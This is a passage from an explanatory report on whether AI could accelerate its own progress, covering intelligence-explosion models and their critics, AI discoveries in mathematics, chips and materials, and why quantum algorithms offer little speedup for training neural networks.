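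| 18 | 187 | 21 |
| 21 | About 19,000 | 49 |
| 24 | Infinite | 141 |

The delay keeps efficiency from becoming infinite and removes most of the second year's growth, but efficiency still rises more than a hundredfold in two years. Each new model also improves on the last by a larger factor, rising from 1.4 for the first to almost three for the eighth. A fixed generation time therefore makes progress slower but more abrupt, because three months of discoveries arrive together.

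Developers can shorten the wait for each improvement by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that need less training. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds. Ord doubts that these quick improvements could drive the whole process of self-improvement, because a fixed model can improve that software only so far.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would be exponential while people do the research. The growth rate would then rise as AI takes over and shortens the generation time, until that time can't fall further and progress settles into a much faster exponential. Progress would level off as the technology nears some limit. This would be a large change of pace, spread over the period in which AI takes over the work.

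Ord also warns against reading too much into a curve that seems headed for infinity. An AI that was perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

These models mostly describe a future in which AI does nearly all the research. Cotra starts from the present and asks how much help Anthropic's researchers must already be getting from AI if the company's AI models are improving twice as fast as before.

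AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

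Better software, in turn, comes from researchers' labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes these matter about equally and have an elasticity of 1, as in the middle row of the first table above on experiments. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner. More hiring used to make up for the growing difficulty, but Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates the labour uplift at about ten, which is much more useful than having ten times as many people.

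This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the match isn't strong confirmation, because METR's trials showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up. The calculation also magnifies any error in the estimate of the overall pace. If software and compute contribute equally and AI caused all of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace implies an initial labour uplift of 2.6 to 25.

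Cotra then considers what happens if better AI keeps increasing the uplift. An extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers have forecast, including the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress.

Her own assumptions show how much AI would have to improve. With equal contributions from software and compute, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, faster progress requires:

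| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

Going from twice the old pace to four times takes more than five times as much uplift. Full automation might provide that much, since the AI workforce could number in the millions and work much faster than people. But full automation would have to arrive within months to fit the extrapolation, and in August Claude was doing only 26% of Anthropic's research with just high-level supervision. The extrapolation describes what could happen if uplift grows very quickly, and current evidence doesn't show that it will.

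### The sceptical case

The best-known recent argument against an intelligence explosion is Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But based on the best data available in September 2026, Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

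*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's main reasons. AI can do only short pieces of research on its own. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

The last of these points is out of date, at least for Anthropic, because METR published its finding of a doubled pace about six weeks after Naam's article. The point about short pieces of research is stronger, because OpenAI's own data show that AI has not fully automated even some of the smaller tasks. But the tasks AI can do are getting longer every few months. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2028 it could complete research projects that take experts several months, if the recent trend continues.

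Rising research requirements don't rule out accelerating progress either. In the simple model, every doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, whatever the value of r. With r = 1.9, it takes 1.44 times as much, and progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles. Naam needs to show that the amount of research required more than doubles each time. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. They concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Their findings are evidence for a lower r, but not for an r below 1.

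Naam's estimate is far below most of the others. Naam puts the feedback at only 10% to 20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, while the central estimates of r range from 0.8 to 4. Part of the difference may be that r describes research done entirely by AI, but Naam's figure reflects the AI systems of 2026, which still leave much of the work to people. Chan and colleagues agree that AI doesn't yet help enough to cause an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

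Another objection, raised by Naam (2026) in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel may be less effective than many people believe. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction and repeated work will increase as a company uses more agents and computing power. If so, λ is well below 1, and the estimate of 1.40 behind the tenfold speed-up in a year and a half is far too high.

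Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues the opposite. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, an OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible, since researchers can check results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Many advances also come from persistence and combining ideas from nearby fields. He expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

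The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because checking a proof takes a computer far less work than checking a new training method. In Epoch AI's test, models also fell far short of a method that people had invented. But AI could drive this loop without mastering every profession. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. An AI could have these weaknesses and still be very good at AI research.

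Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible limits on data, chips, experiments and the skills that AI research requires, and didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also describe the numbers in their model as a loose first draft. Measurements so far are consistent with both a speed-up that fades and one that keeps growing.

### How continuous growth could look like a jump

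None of these models requires a sudden breakthrough. In the simple model, efficiency rises along a smooth curve, with each doubling taking somewhat less time than the last. But people judge AI by the systems that companies release, and the difference in capability between one release and the next could become very large.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first five doublings take about 14 months and make software 32 times as efficient. The next four take about three months and make it another 16 times as efficient. Someone who looked only at the start and end of those three months would see a huge leap, although the doublings had kept shortening at the same rate as before.

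Suppose overall progress reaches ten times its recent pace and a company releases a model every two months. Each release would then bring 20 months of progress at the old rate, or about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is almost as large as the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which took 15 months. Because two months pass between releases, each one gains 18 months on the old trend.

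The steps would be smaller if only software progress became ten times as fast. Software and training compute have recently contributed similar amounts to effective compute, so if training compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be five to six times as fast. A release every two months would still contain ten months to a year of progress.

AI Impacts would count the first such release as a jump of up to a year and a half, but would soon treat the faster pace as the new trend.

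Secrecy could make public progress come in much larger steps. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules don't adequately cover this use. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a company that released nothing for six months would give the public five years of progress in a day. If it waited a little over 13 months, the new model would be ten years ahead of the old trend, which would count as a substantial jump on AI Impacts' scale.

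A company might hold models back to test them for safety, or because it would rather use its chips for research than for customers. Competition discourages this, since a rival could release a similar model first. But when progress is faster, the same delay leaves a rival further behind. At ten times the old pace, a rival two months behind the leader would trail by as much progress as used to take 20 months, and the leader might no longer feel pressure to release anything.

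Outsiders could get earlier warning if companies reported how capable their internal models are and how long each new generation takes to develop. Ord suggests requiring companies to report generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A shrinking generation time would show that the loop was speeding up before its results reached the public. Growth could also accelerate with a fixed generation time, if each model improved on the last by more than the previous one had.

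## Automated discovery in mathematics, chips and materials

AI systems also make discoveries outside AI software, and some of these could make AI cheaper to train or run. A better chip, for example, would let a company do more computation for the same money. AI's output has risen most abruptly in mathematics, so mathematics is a good field for checking whether a burst of discoveries speeds up AI progress.

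### Mathematics in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 fell in the six months to early December 2026. The best earlier year had seen four solutions, and the whole period from 1992 to 2025 had seen fewer than 32. At the average pace of those 34 years, the six months contained more than 34 years of progress, which easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. The pace can't last on this particular list, because at that rate the remaining 68 problems would run out in about a year.

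The largest batch came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

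One of the October papers brought mathematicians closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. If it is true, all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

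Models look less capable in a controlled test, where they are given specific problems to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Bloom had picked the 68 from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty, so a low score isn't surprising. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that people announce successes and not failures, which makes AI look more reliable than it is.

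The low success rate helps explain why output rose so suddenly. If a model goes from solving one problem in a thousand to solving one in eleven, 4,000 attempts produce over 360 results instead of four. A model that usually fails can still transform a field, as long as attempts are cheap to run and somebody can pick out the right answers.

### Checking a proof overnight

Correct answers are unusually easy to identify in mathematics because software can check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

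Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists their checks. They checked that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis and that Alpöge's files compiled without errors. Two tools then confirmed that the files proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

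Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein repeated the computer checks within a day and, with the help of AI, began a guide for human readers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove. So even in mathematics, people may have to wait before they can apply the ideas in a new result elsewhere, unless they leave that to AI too.

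Fast checking lets a company trust a result without waiting for experts. It also lets the company give a model vast numbers of practice problems and mark its answers reliably. Few other sciences allow either. For example, researchers eventually have to make a new chip, or give a new drug to patients, to find out whether it works.

### Security holes, theorems and faster algorithms

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in public records up to August. The clearest change was in cybersecurity, where researchers use AI to search software for vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker could exploit. The last column of this table scales the 2026 count up to a full year:

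| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | 2026 rate as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 |

Some of the rise in discovered vulnerabilities may come from people spending more on the search. The real-world effect was also smaller than that rise suggests. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities discovered grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%.

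In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month doubled between January and July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of solved problems can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. METR's cautious conclusion about mathematics was out of date within two months, when OpenAI released its 372 results.

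METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of algorithmic progress. Stockfish, a free chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that pace. AI had contributed one small change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors had cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019. AI made five of the contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

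This is puzzling, because a computer can check a faster program almost as easily as a proof. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists optimisation among the kinds of work in which AI agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. That could well be true of methods for training AI, but it can't explain Stockfish, whose developers work in public. A likelier explanation there is that people have already found most of the easy improvements, which would leave less for AI to find, however quickly it can check its results.

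### Matrix multiplication and the cost of training

The new mathematical result closest to AI training concerns matrix multiplication, the multiplying of large tables of numbers that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method needs about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, and in November released a paper arguing that it can't go any lower.

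By AI Impacts' method, the drop in the exponent to 2.25 is an enormous jump. The exponent fell by only about 0.004 between 1990 and 2024, and at that pace the drop would have taken almost a thousand years longer. At the average pace since 1969, it would have taken about 13 years longer.

Yet it hasn't made training any cheaper. The exponent only describes how quickly the work grows as the tables get larger. The total also depends on a fixed factor, which can be any size. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the work a thousandfold if the fixed factor stayed the same. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that comes as close as desired to the new exponent, but calls it "galactic" because its fixed factor is enormous. If that factor were a trillion, the algorithm would beat the ordinary method only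 for tables with more than 10¹⁶ rows. AI developers generally don't even use Strassen's method, because it moves more data and loses some accuracy.

OpenAI's model also found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process signals. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new method's running time as n log^0.9999999999999 n, compared with n log n for the old one. Even for a trillion numbers, the saving is far less than one part in a billion. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them.

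The savings that AI companies have reported come from engineering. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. At OpenAI, according to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. The improved speculator made text generation over 15% more efficient. This also makes reinforcement learning more efficient, since models generate so much text during it.

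### Better chips

Forethought's two hardware loops, better chip designs and more chip production, are much slower than the software loop:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design and test a new AI chip | 2 to 3 years |
| Manufacture the chips | 3 to 5 months |
| Package and test them | About 6 weeks |
| Build and equip a new chip factory | 3 to 5 years |
| Connect a new power plant to the US grid | Nearly 5 years |

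Designers first decide what a chip should do, then write a detailed description of its circuits and simulate it to find mistakes. Next they arrange millions or billions of components on the chip and work out the wiring. A factory makes the first samples, and if those have a fault, the designers correct it and wait months for new ones.

AI has helped with chip layout for several years. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers described a reinforcement learning program, later named AlphaChip, that could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the program in 2023 and found that older methods usually did better. Google's team replied that the group had left out AlphaChip's preliminary training and used far less computing power. Google kept using the program for its own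 AI chips. In Trillium, its 2024 chip, AlphaChip arranged 25 blocks with about 6% less wiring than the engineers' layouts.

Shorter wires save some power, but 6% less wiring doesn't make a chip 6% faster. Saving a few months on the layout also leaves most of the two to three years. AI might save more time by finding mistakes before a factory makes the samples. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects produced a chip that worked correctly the first time. If AI could help most of the others avoid a second round of samples, new designs would arrive months earlier.

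### More chips, and the power to run them

Making more chips eventually requires more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to construct. After construction, engineers have to install the machines and learn to make chips with few defects. The machines that print the finest patterns are also scarce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sold 44 in 2024.

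Chips also need electricity. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier. A company can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024, xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. But xAI started with an existing building and bought chips that were already made. If many companies tried the same thing at once, they would run short of turbines and chips.

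AI could help plan factories, schedule the work and reduce defects, but people still pour the concrete and install the machines. This loop could run much faster if robots did that work, though building the robots first would also take factories.

### Automated laboratories

New materials could improve chips by carrying signals with less resistance or losing less energy as heat. AI can search for candidates far faster than people can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published 2.2 million new crystal structures predicted by its program GNoME, including 381,000 that it considered the most stable. Scientists previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals. Independent researchers had already made 736 of GNoME's structures in the laboratory.

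A stable crystal isn't necessarily new or useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, which would make them unsuitable for computers.

Making the materials is a harder test. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and AI to interpret X-ray measurements of the results. When an attempt fails, the software changes the recipe and tries again. Its researchers reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

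Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues rechecked the data and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The robots had worked quickly, but the automatic interpretation wasn't reliable enough to establish what they had made. In mathematics, by contrast, the checker is the most reliable part of the process.

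A widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that company scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

Even after a material works in the laboratory, using it to make a faster chip takes much more work. Engineers must find a way to lay it down in a film perhaps a few atoms thick, evenly across a whole wafer, without damaging the other layers. They have to show that it will last for years, then adapt the factory's machines and redesign the chip to use it. For example, by the 1990s the industry knew that the insulating layer in its transistors was getting too thin and leaking current. Researchers were studying hafnium compounds as a replacement by the end of the decade, but Intel didn't sell chips that used them until 2007. If finding the right compound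 takes two years out of ten, an AI that finds it instantly shortens the whole process by only a fifth.

### From a sudden discovery to a gradual gain

A delay by itself would only postpone a jump. What spreads it out is that factories make chips a batch at a time. Suppose a new design doubles the power of every AI chip made from a certain day on, while factories keep making as many as they had planned. If the computing power sold each quarter otherwise keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any old chips, the world's total supply of AI computing power would change as follows:

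| Time after the switch | Computing power above the old trend |
|---|---|
| On the day | 0% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 94% |

The supply ends up about nine months ahead of its old trend, but the gain is spread over about three years. The real change would be even slower because factories take time to switch to a new design.

One company could get a more sudden benefit by buying all the early chips and using them for a single training run. Suppose these chips were ten times as powerful as the old ones, and the company could buy just as many. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance of AI chips for a given price improves by about 30% a year, so if the new chips cost the same as the old ones, they would be almost nine years ahead of that trend. But training compute grows fivefold a year, mostly because companies buy more chips and run them for longer,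 so a tenfold increase equals only about 17 months of that growth. Since better software has recently contributed about as much to AI progress as compute, the model would be eight or nine months ahead of the overall trend in AI, which is a noticeable jump but a small one for such a large improvement in chips.

Hardware discoveries are much more likely to change the pace of AI progress than to cause a large jump. If AI kept shortening the time needed to design chips and build factories, computing power would grow faster year after year. Outsiders would get some warning, because it is hard to hide a new factory or an order for a power station. A discovery that made existing chips more productive would give less warning, because a company could apply it to all its machines within days.

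## Quantum algorithms for training neural networks

Quantum computers do a different kind of calculation from ordinary chips, and they are faster only on problems for which somebody has found a suitable quantum algorithm. A better ordinary chip, by contrast, runs all AI software faster. The quantum speedup is enormous on a few problems, which is why some people hope that quantum computers could suddenly make AI training much cheaper.

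### Qubits, superposition and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, describe the superposition. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability that a measurement gives the corresponding value. Measuring the qubit destroys the superposition and leaves the qubit as either 0 or 1.

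A group of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, so 40 qubits have about a trillion amplitudes. A single operation can change all of them at once. But measuring the 40 qubits gives just one string of 40 bits, and it is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state and measure the copies.

A quantum computer can therefore calculate the results for a trillion candidates together, but a measurement would show the result for only one of them, at random. An ordinary computer could do the same by picking a candidate at random and doing one calculation. To do better, a quantum algorithm has to use negative amplitudes. If several paths through a calculation lead to the same string, their amplitudes can add up or cancel out, and a good algorithm makes them cancel for wrong answers and add up for right ones. Researchers know how to do this for only a few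 kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. For most other software, a quantum computer would be slower and more expensive than an ordinary one.

### Grover's search

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps. It takes as input a calculation that recognises the right item, and outputs that item's position.

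With four items, each position starts with an amplitude of 1/2. The algorithm first flips the sign of the right item's amplitude, which becomes −1/2, so the average of the four is 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong ones go from 1/2 to 0 and the right one goes from −1/2 to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it. Longer lists take more rounds of these two steps, about 785 for a million items. An ordinary computer would need 500,000 checks on average. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better on a list with no structure.

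A variant finds the item with the lowest score. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) considered using it to choose the settings for a training run, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. It could also help a reinforcement learning system choose the best of many possible actions.

The paper lists three conditions for choosing settings this way. Trying N² random settings has to work better than a smarter ordinary method that tries only N. The same settings must always give the same loss, because random variation can ruin the search. And without a quantum memory for the full dataset, a small sample has to substitute for it. The quantum computer would also have to do each trial training run in superposition, so ordinary chips couldn't help with the part that takes the most computation.

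### Solving equations with HHL

The HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, solves systems of linear equations. These have the form Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to find. Fitting a line to data means solving such a system. For n equations, a good method on an ordinary computer takes time roughly proportional to n, while the time HHL takes grows only with the logarithm of n, which is about 40 for a trillion equations.

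However, HHL's input and output are quantum states, not ordinary lists of numbers. The input's amplitudes are proportional to the numbers in b, and the output's to those in x. Measuring the output gives one position in the list, with larger entries more likely to come up. If x were the trillion parameters of a neural network, 40 qubits could hold it, but reading out all the parameters would take at least about a trillion runs, which would cancel the entire speedup. HHL is more useful for questions with short answers, such as a few coefficients.

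Gundlach and colleagues also give conditions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed in 2015. The computer must prepare b quickly, and each row of A must contain only a few nonzero numbers. A's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that A can stretch a list of numbers, must also be small, because HHL takes longer as this ratio grows. Gundlach and colleagues think AI training is unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

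One of several possible ways to use HHL in training is in Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose better updates to the parameters. The method needs a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is far too large for ordinary computers. HHL might handle the table itself, but getting the data in and the answer out would still take at least as many steps as there are parameters.

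In 2021, Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the fact that training a very wide network is almost the same as solving a system of linear equations. They checked that a standard dataset of handwritten digits met HHL's conditions. But the method gives only the trained network's answers, not its parameters, so a company couldn't run the network on ordinary chips afterwards.

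### Multiplying matrices

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. The quantum method takes two tables with N rows and N columns and computes their complete product, with each entry correct to within an error ε, in about N²/ε steps. The ordinary method takes about N³ steps, which is N × ε times as many. In the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, N is about 16,000, so with an error of 1%, the quantum method would need about 160 times fewer steps.

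In theory, the advantage over the best known ordinary method is even smaller. That method, from OpenAI in October 2026, takes about N^2.25 steps, so the quantum method reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most 11 at this size. Neither method is practical, for different reasons.

A quantum method for attention also offers a modest gain. It would need about 100 times fewer steps on a million-token text in which each token depended strongly on only 100 others.

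### A slowdown of ten trillion

Saving steps helps only if each step isn't too slow or expensive. Gundlach and colleagues compared how many operations per second a dollar buys on each kind of computer.

IBM rented out a 27-qubit processor for $1.60 a second. It ran about 2 million operations a second, and error correction would slow that a hundredfold, so a dollar would buy about 10,000 reliable operations. Different qubits can work at the same time, which raises the total to roughly 100,000. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 to $4 an hour. A dollar therefore rents one for about a thousand seconds, enough for about 10¹⁸ operations.

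For the same money, AI chips do 10¹³ (ten trillion) times as many operations per second as a quantum computer. Slower quantum operations account for a factor of about 1,000, error correction for 100, and the larger number of operations that AI chips do in parallel for 100 million. The true gap is even larger, because this comparison counts one quantum logic operation as equal to one multiplication, which takes many logic operations.

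Grover's search is worth using only if the steps it saves make up for this slowdown. If each quantum step counts as 10¹³ ordinary operations, Grover's search and classical search need the same number of operations when 10¹³ × √N = N, or N = 10²⁶. The table shows the number of operations for both methods on this basis.

| Items to search | Ordinary search | Grover's search | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
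| 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁹ | Ordinary, by 10 million times |
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | Ordinary, by 1,000 times |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Equal |
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | Quantum, by 100 times |

The full forecast, which also allows for changes in hardware over time, puts the search size needed for tuning a network at about 10²⁴. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of had several hundred trials. With 400 trials, Grover's algorithm would speed up the search by at most a factor of 20. For choosing actions in reinforcement learning, they estimate that more than 10²⁰ options would be needed, but a language model typically chooses its next token from about 100,000.

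Even a big enough search would take too long. Grover's rounds have to run one after another, and a list of 10²⁴ items needs about 10¹² of them. At 20,000 reliable operations a second, that takes over a year and a half, even if each check is a single operation. Tuning would take far longer, because each check is a whole training run. Using 100 quantum computers would make the search only ten times as fast, because each would search a hundredth of the list and search time grows with the square root of the list's length.

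The prospects are no better for matrix multiplication. If we ignore the extra computation needed for accuracy, the quantum method matches the ordinary one only when the matrices have 10¹³ rows. Multiplying two matrices of that size with the ordinary method would take 10³⁹ operations, about two trillion times as many as the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

An algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of N has a much better chance, because it would break even at about 500 trillion items. That is similar to the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exist. Gundlach and colleagues think clustering is one of the more promising uses. AI developers use it to find duplicates in their training data and choose a varied selection. The main obstacle is getting the data into the quantum computer.

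### Loading the data

A quantum computer that has to read N items one by one needs at least N steps, which removes most of the advantage. Many of the proposals therefore assume a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which stores ordinary data but lets the computer look up many addresses in superposition and get back a superposition of the data stored there.

The best-known design, the "bucket brigade", is a branching tree of switches called routers. According to *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026), N memory cells need N − 1 routers, so eight cells need seven routers on three levels. The first qubit of the address sets the top router to left or right. The next qubit passes through it and sets a router on the second level, and so on down the tree. Another qubit then follows the path to the selected cell, picks up the data and returns. Finally, the address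 qubits leave the tree in reverse order.

Ordinary memory also has a huge number of parts, but only a few switch during each lookup. In a QRAM, the address can be a superposition of every path through its tree of routers. Checking which routers are in use would destroy the superposition, so the control electronics have to act on all of them for every lookup, which takes energy in proportion to the size of the memory.

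In *QRAM* (2023), Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew concluded that large, reliable and cheap QRAM is unlikely, and that people should consider it infeasible until someone shows otherwise. But they couldn't prove it impossible.

In *Scalable Passive QRAM*, Jain, Dalzell and Hann (2026) have since found a theoretical way around the energy problem. In their design, the manufacturer builds fixed connections between the qubits, and a lookup runs by itself once the computer starts it. The energy for each lookup grows only with the logarithm of the memory size. They estimate that one 300-millimetre wafer, the largest that chip factories use, could hold about 500 megabytes.

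Nobody has built this device, and recent experiments with the older kind of QRAM stored four and eight bits. At two bytes a token, the text that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro would fill more than 100,000 of the proposed wafers. Up to 10% of lookups would also go wrong. Jain and colleagues describe a way to correct the errors, but the ordinary computing it requires again grows in proportion to the memory.

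Some algorithms tolerate lookup errors better than others. HHL makes relatively few lookups, while Grover's search of a large list makes an enormous number, so each lookup has to be almost perfect. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on QRAM might restrict some algorithms to around 2⁴⁰ items, or about a trillion. Grover's search needs a hundred trillion times as many items to break even.

### How ordinary algorithms caught up

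Even a perfect QRAM wouldn't guarantee a large advantage. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. Its running time grew only with the logarithm of the size of its input, a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) explains that the best ordinary algorithms of the time were exponentially slower.

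Then Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, showed that an ordinary computer could do almost as well if its data was stored the same way. The quantum algorithm assumed that the data was already stored with the squares of the numbers in each row added in pairs, then those sums added in pairs, and so on.

The ordinary algorithm can quickly pick an entry at random, with a probability proportional to the entry's square. It starts from the total of the squares in a row and repeatedly chooses one of two halves, in proportion to their sums, until it reaches a single entry. For a row of a million entries, this takes 20 choices. Large entries come up most often, and they matter most for finding the main patterns in the table, so a limited sample is enough. The quantum algorithm outputs just a random sample, so the ordinary algorithm doesn't have to calculate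 the whole answer either.

The exponential advantage had come from the way the data was stored. Replacing a quantum algorithm with a comparable ordinary one is called dequantization. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) extends the idea to clustering, regression and several other standard methods of data analysis. The ordinary algorithms work best when a few main patterns explain most of the data. HHL therefore keeps an exponential advantage only if the table has many independent patterns and Aaronson's conditions are met.

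### The gains that remain

Dequantization still leaves a difference in speed between quantum and ordinary computers. According to *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023), the running time of Tang's first algorithm grew with the 24th power of a number that depends on how many separate patterns the table contains. Doubling that number would make the algorithm about 17 million times slower.

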